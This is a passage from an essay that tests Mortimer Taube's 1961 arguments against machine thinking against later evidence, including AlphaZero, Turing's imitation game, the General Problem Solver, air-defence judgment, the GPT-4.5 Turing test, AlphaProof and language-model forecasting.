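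In training, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. In its first match, of 100 games, it won 28 against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and drew the other 72. Critics objected that the time limits and settings had handicapped Stockfish. In a later match of 1,000 games, under conditions closer to those of a tournament, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. In a minute, AlphaZero looked at fewer than four million positions, a negligible fraction of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations.

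People have since learned from AlphaZero. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that corresponded to general ideas about play and were rare in human games. They gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions and then tested them on new puzzles. All four did better than before. The sample was small, and practice alone may account for part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that the network contains general ideas about chess that a person can learn and apply to new positions, not just a store of past games.

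### Learning in the human sense

Taube's best reply is that none of this is learning as people learn. According to its catalogue description, Taube's book examines the evidence for machines that "learn in the same sense as humans learn", and a program that adjusts weights may improve without learning in that sense. Samuel claimed less, saying only that his computer behaved in a way which, in people or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning". He also wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in". He told Burck that his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, with analysis that was "detailed but unimaginative".

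By contrast, American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* describes Samuel's program as learning the game "in much the same way that people do", because it drew lessons from its wins and losses. The disagreement will persist as long as neither side specifies which features of human learning matter. The fact that the program only adjusts numbers does not by itself settle whether it learns, since human learning apparently consists largely of changes in the strength of connections between brain cells.

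There are, however, observable differences between how people and machines learn. Shannon noted that a person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, whereas a computer of his time needed an exact description that included every exception. AlphaZero did not need the description, but it needed a huge number of examples. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play about 146,000 games, and AlphaZero played 300 times as many. A chess player who takes up shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, already knows that an exposed king is in danger, but AlphaZero started shogi from random moves.

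One could test this by giving a person and a program the rules of a game that is new to both, letting each play fifty games, then changing one rule and seeing how well they adapt. AlphaZero would fail, since fifty games would barely alter its network. Current language models have a better chance, because one can explain the new rule to them in a sentence without retraining them, though they have already been trained on far more text than any person has read. If "the human sense" of learning means learning quickly and applying the lessons to new situations, then a program that matched people on many such games would refute Taube's claim, and consistent failure would support it.

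A defender of Taube might say instead that human learning involves an understanding of what one is doing that no performance could reveal. As with translation, that would give no reason to expect poor results from a machine. Shannon anticipated this reply in 1950, when he wrote that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

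## Turing's test, brains compared with computers, and human judgment

Researchers could admit that their programs translated badly and played poor chess, and still reply that no one had shown that a thinking machine was impossible. Taube devoted a chapter to this reply, "Possibility as a Guide to Research Activity" (pp. 9–20). In his later chapter on learning-machines, he remarked that such reasoning makes science "indistinguishable from superstition" (pp. 46–47).

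### When possibility is a reason for research

The argument from possibility works well against the claim that a thinking machine is impossible. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) argues that whether a computer can do something is a mathematical question, so only a mathematical proof could show that no computer can. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop running. There is no generally accepted proof of this kind about thinking, and Rapaport concludes that there is no logical reason to expect AI to fall short of human intelligence. This reasoning assumes that thinking is something one can compute or fail to compute. Taube would probably have rejected that assumption, because he held that experience is mainly a matter of feeling.

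The mere possibility of success is a weak reason for spending money. A project that costs $1 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded is a good bet only if its chance of success is better than one in a hundred. A funder who learns that nothing forbids success learns only that the chance is not known to be zero. It could still be one in ten or one in ten billion. Physicists in 1939 had evidence beyond the fact that no known law forbade a nuclear chain reaction. Experiments had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which might split other nuclei.

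Taube was right to ask for such evidence, and some researchers had it, since Samuel's checkers program did improve with practice. A cheap experiment can be worth running even when success is unlikely, because the funder learns something about the odds from the result. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote in 1962 that such research would do little harm if it were cheap. But computers were expensive, and the public was paying for them. Bardi notes that Weinberg agreed with Taube that science should face the same criticism as the arts.

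Taube's conclusion also needs more support than a lack of evidence for the opposing view. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could do the job. Similarly, someone who tries to write down the rules of translation and gives up has not shown that the task is impossible.

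### Turing's game and the informality of behaviour

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a computer took the man's place. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a computer from a person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes of questioning.

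Turing then answered nine objections. One of them, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, closely resembles Taube's argument. According to this objection, nobody can write a set of rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. A driver may have rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but no rule for when a fault makes both appear together. The conclusion is that people do not live by a complete set of rules and so cannot be machines.

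Turing replied that this confuses *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can know and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person who has no complete rules of conduct may still behave according to complete laws, and Turing thought that no amount of searching could justify saying that there are no such laws. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one, although the program followed rules completely.

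The distinction bears on Taube's first premise, that a machine can carry out only what people have formalized. Rules of conduct are much like the rules for a task. A translator who cannot state the rules of translation still has a brain that works by laws of nature. If a computer could calculate the consequences of those laws closely enough, it could translate even though nobody had written a rule about translation.

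Turing did not show that the laws are simple enough for a computer to use. He suggested the more practical route of building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drew a similar distinction and used it against AI researchers. A planet moves according to differential equations without solving them, and a person's behaviour may likewise obey physical laws without the person following rules. Dreyfus accepted that a computer might in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he thought this hopelessly impractical and no help to researchers who wanted to program thinking as rules applied to facts. His position is more careful than Taube's because it allows for a machine that does not use such rules. The neural networks behind current AI are roughly such machines, though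 they do not simulate the physics of a brain either.

### Brains and computers

Taube attacked the doctrine, which he called "Man-Machine Identity", that the human brain is "nothing but" a machine, so another machine can simulate it (p. 76). In 1960 he had made a related complaint about Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Vieira and Karpinski report that Taube thought Wiener had oversimplified machine learning by discussing chess machines and learning machines together, which could lead readers to mistake a simulation for the real thing.

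The comparison of brains with computers owed much to a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They described an idealized nerve cell that either fires or does not at each tick of a clock. It fires if, at the previous tick, the number of its exciting inputs that fired reached a threshold and none of its inhibiting inputs fired. If a cell has two exciting inputs, A and B, and a threshold of two, it fires only after both have fired together, so it computes "A and B". With a threshold of one it computes "A or B", and an inhibiting input C adds "and not C". McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any statement built this way from earlier firings, one can design a net with a cell that fires exactly when the statement is true. They added that such a net, given an unlimited tape to write on, can compute whatever Turing's mathematical model of a computer can.

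These results are about idealized cells. McCulloch and Pitts did not think a net was a factual explanation of part of the nervous system just because it behaved like that part. They also believed that the thresholds of real cells vary continuously with electrical and chemical conditions.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, inferred from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's work that a suitable neural net can do anything that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words. This is the converse of Taube's first premise, that a machine can do a thing *only* if people can formalize it. Von Neumann also doubted that people could completely describe, for example, how they see that two shapes are alike. He suggested in a 1948 lecture that the simplest description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual brain. A trained neural network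 is a description of that sort, a vast collection of numbers that performs the task but that nobody can restate as a short list of rules.

In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), von Neumann described the nervous system as partly digital and partly analog, not as a digital computer. He estimated that it works to only two or three decimal places, and at that precision the long calculations of an ordinary computer would go badly wrong. He concluded that whatever logic and mathematics the brain uses must differ considerably from what people write on paper.

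Two systems can produce the same results in different ways. To multiply 17 by 24, a person might add 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, while a binary computer might add 17 × 16 = 272 and 17 × 8 = 136. Both get 408, but by different steps. Taube therefore had good reason to resist the inference that a machine that does what a brain does must also work the way a brain works.

But builders of machines do not need that step, because a machine can match what people do by some other process. Pings (1963), a medical librarian in Detroit who cited Taube's book, missed this in *The Specter of Automated Creativity*. He rightly observed that sharing some attributes with a thing is very different from being the same thing. He then noted that a computer would need an astronomical time to examine every chess game, and that people play chess without doing so and must therefore rely on something other than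 formal logic. He concluded that a creative computer would have to replicate a human being. That does not follow, because a computer can also play well without examining every game, and can do so by methods that no human player uses.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did claim that a computer program could work the way human thought does. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they built the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s and presented it as a simulation of human thought. Its method, *means-ends analysis*, was to compare the current situation with the goal, pick out a difference, and look in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If the operation could not be applied to the situation, GPS set a subgoal of changing the situation so that it could.

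One of its exercises was to turn the logical formula R · (¬P → Q), which means "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) · R, which means "Q or P, and R". A simplified version runs as follows:

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. For a difference in order, the table lists the rule that A · B may become B · A. The result is (¬P → Q) · R.
2. The bracket has an arrow where the goal has "or". For a difference in connective, the table lists the rule that ¬A → B may become A ∨ B. The result is (P ∨ Q) · R.
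3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives (Q ∨ P) · R, which is the goal.

The programmers did not need to know the solution in advance, since they told GPS only what kinds of steps to try. But someone had to put every new kind of problem into symbols and supply the operations. GPS could work only on what people had already formalized, which fits Taube's first premise well.

Taube thought the claims for GPS went far beyond this. Bardi, drawing on Garvey, reports that Taube considered them an egregious case of scientific overreach, since the program worked in controlled settings but had little in common with how people use context to solve problems. Garvey treats the attack as an analysis of the "social construction" of thinking machines, meaning how researchers' language and their citations of one another can make a machine seem more real than it is. Garvey's title therefore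 says that the "General Problem Solver" does not exist. Taube was similarly suspicious of the word "science", which he said had become "an accolade" (pp. 122–123).

The objection to the name is fair. GPS was general in that its search method was separate from the subject matter, but in practice it solved a small range of puzzles. The claim about human thought had some support. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with what a student said aloud while working on a logic exercise, and many of the steps matched. That is evidence of how one student solved one kind of exercise, but little evidence of how people settle a quarrel or plan a career, for which nobody has a table of differences. The weaknesses of GPS also leave open whether a more general program is possible, and today's language models work on problems in many fields without anyone first translating each problem into symbols.

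### Judgment in air defence

Taube gave two chapters to the relations between people and machines. The chapter on defence systems (pp. 80–98) is among the longest in the book, and its subject was topical. According to Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), the US Air Force began developing nearly two dozen "command and control systems" in the late 1950s. Most descended from SAGE, the Semiautomatic Ground Environment, which sent data from a network of radar stations to large centres where computers assisted human operators.

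The following example is a reconstruction of how Taube's argument applies to such a system. Radar picks up an unidentified aircraft, and an officer has to decide whether to shoot it down. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *L* the harm of letting a hostile aircraft through, and *C* the harm of destroying an innocent one. Shooting does less harm on average if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

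If *L* equals *C*, the officer should shoot only when *p* is above one half. If *L* is a hundred times *C*, a probability of 1 percent is enough. A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but someone has to supply the three numbers, and most of the judgment goes into choosing them.

An incident from October 1960 shows how hard even *p* can be to estimate. A new warning radar in Greenland reported a massive missile attack after its beams bounced off the rising moon. Officers at the North American air defence headquarters doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, a fact the radar data did not contain. Engineers could have given the computer Khrushchev's travel plans, but only if they had foreseen that these might matter. This is the same difficulty as in Bar-Hillel's toy box example, and it is a good reason to keep people in charge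 of such systems. It does not show that every possible machine would lack the relevant knowledge.

Describing what a computer does as a "decision" makes it easy to overlook how much people contribute. Pings gives the example of an airline clerk who checks a computer for a seat and learns that the flight is full. One can say the computer decided the passenger cannot go, though it only looked up a number.

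### The mathematics of relevance

Shortly before he died, Taube returned to the subject of human judgment, this time in his own field. Engineers had begun to rate retrieval systems by two figures. *Recall* is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds. *Relevance*, now usually called *precision*, is the share of the documents found that are relevant. If a collection holds 100 relevant reports and a narrow search returns 50 reports, 40 of them relevant, its recall is 40 percent and its precision is 80 percent. A broader search that returns 200 reports, 80 of them relevant, has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 40 percent. Many researchers believed that a fixed mathematical relationship connected the two figures.

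In *A Note on the Pseudo-Mathematics of Relevance* (1965), Taube objected that the same writers used "relevance" for a user's frankly subjective opinion and then for a quantity in an equation. He considered this worse than careless ambiguity if it lent a doctrine "mathematical validity which it does not have". According to Vieira and Karpinski, he accepted that a search returning many documents will probably include irrelevant ones and that a search returning few will probably miss relevant ones. But he doubted that anyone could measure relevance accurately across different systems.

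Subjective judgments can still be consistent enough to measure. Resnick and Savage (1964), in *The consistency of human judgments of relevance*, asked people to judge whether documents were relevant to their general interests, using material such as citations, keywords or the full text, and found that they could do so consistently. An engineer can therefore measure how well a system serves a particular group of users. Taube's objection still holds against treating the result as a property of the system alone, because a system with 80 percent precision for one chemist may have 30 percent for another.

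The same complaint applies to his own 1961 argument if it shifts between the two senses of "formalized".

### Conversation, proof and forecasting

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the results of running Turing's test with language models. Their 284 participants played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, so they identified the program correctly in 27 percent of those games, far below the 70 percent that Turing had allowed.

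Without the instructions about personality, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of the time, so some of its success came from its manner. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's remarks back into questions, won 23 percent, so even a simple program can sometimes fool an interrogator. Still, GPT-4.5's result is strong evidence against the idea that a machine can converse only if someone has written the rules of conversation. Jones and Bergen described a character in ordinary English, without anyone telling the model what that character would say about a topic such as the weather.

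Whether GPT-4.5 was thinking is a separate question. The philosopher Wolfe Mays argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) that in human thinking "feeling and conation are inextricably intermingled", conation being wanting and striving. If thinking requires feeling, as Taube's remarks on experience also suggest, a typed conversation cannot show whether a program thinks, because a program without feelings might produce the same words. Turing's answer was that people have no better evidence about one another, and usually just politely assume that everyone thinks. This assumption is reasonable between people, who have similar bodies and brains, but less clearly so for a program trained to reproduce what people write.

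In mathematics, one can check a machine's result without taking a view on whether the machine thinks. In July 2024, DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. People first translated the problems into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. AlphaProof then searched for proofs that Lean would accept, taking up to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

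Lean applies explicit rules to symbols, so its work is formal in exactly Taube's sense. But those rules only determine whether a finished proof is valid. AlphaProof found proofs of three new olympiad problems, even though nobody had written down rules for finding such proofs.

Forecasting comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by judgment. A forecaster might have to estimate how likely a government is to fall by March, and no rule states how much weight to give a rumour of a cabinet quarrel. One can still score the forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the government falls and 0.7² = 0.49 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Danny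 Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a system that searched news articles and used language models to estimate probabilities. It averaged 0.179, not far behind the 0.149 of the combined forecasts from people on forecasting websites.

In the air-defence example, a good forecaster supplies *p*. Scores of this kind do not test the choice of *L* and *C*, the harms on each side. A language model will also propose figures for those, but no later event can show that the model, or an officer, correctly weighed the lives on the ground against the lives in the aircraft.
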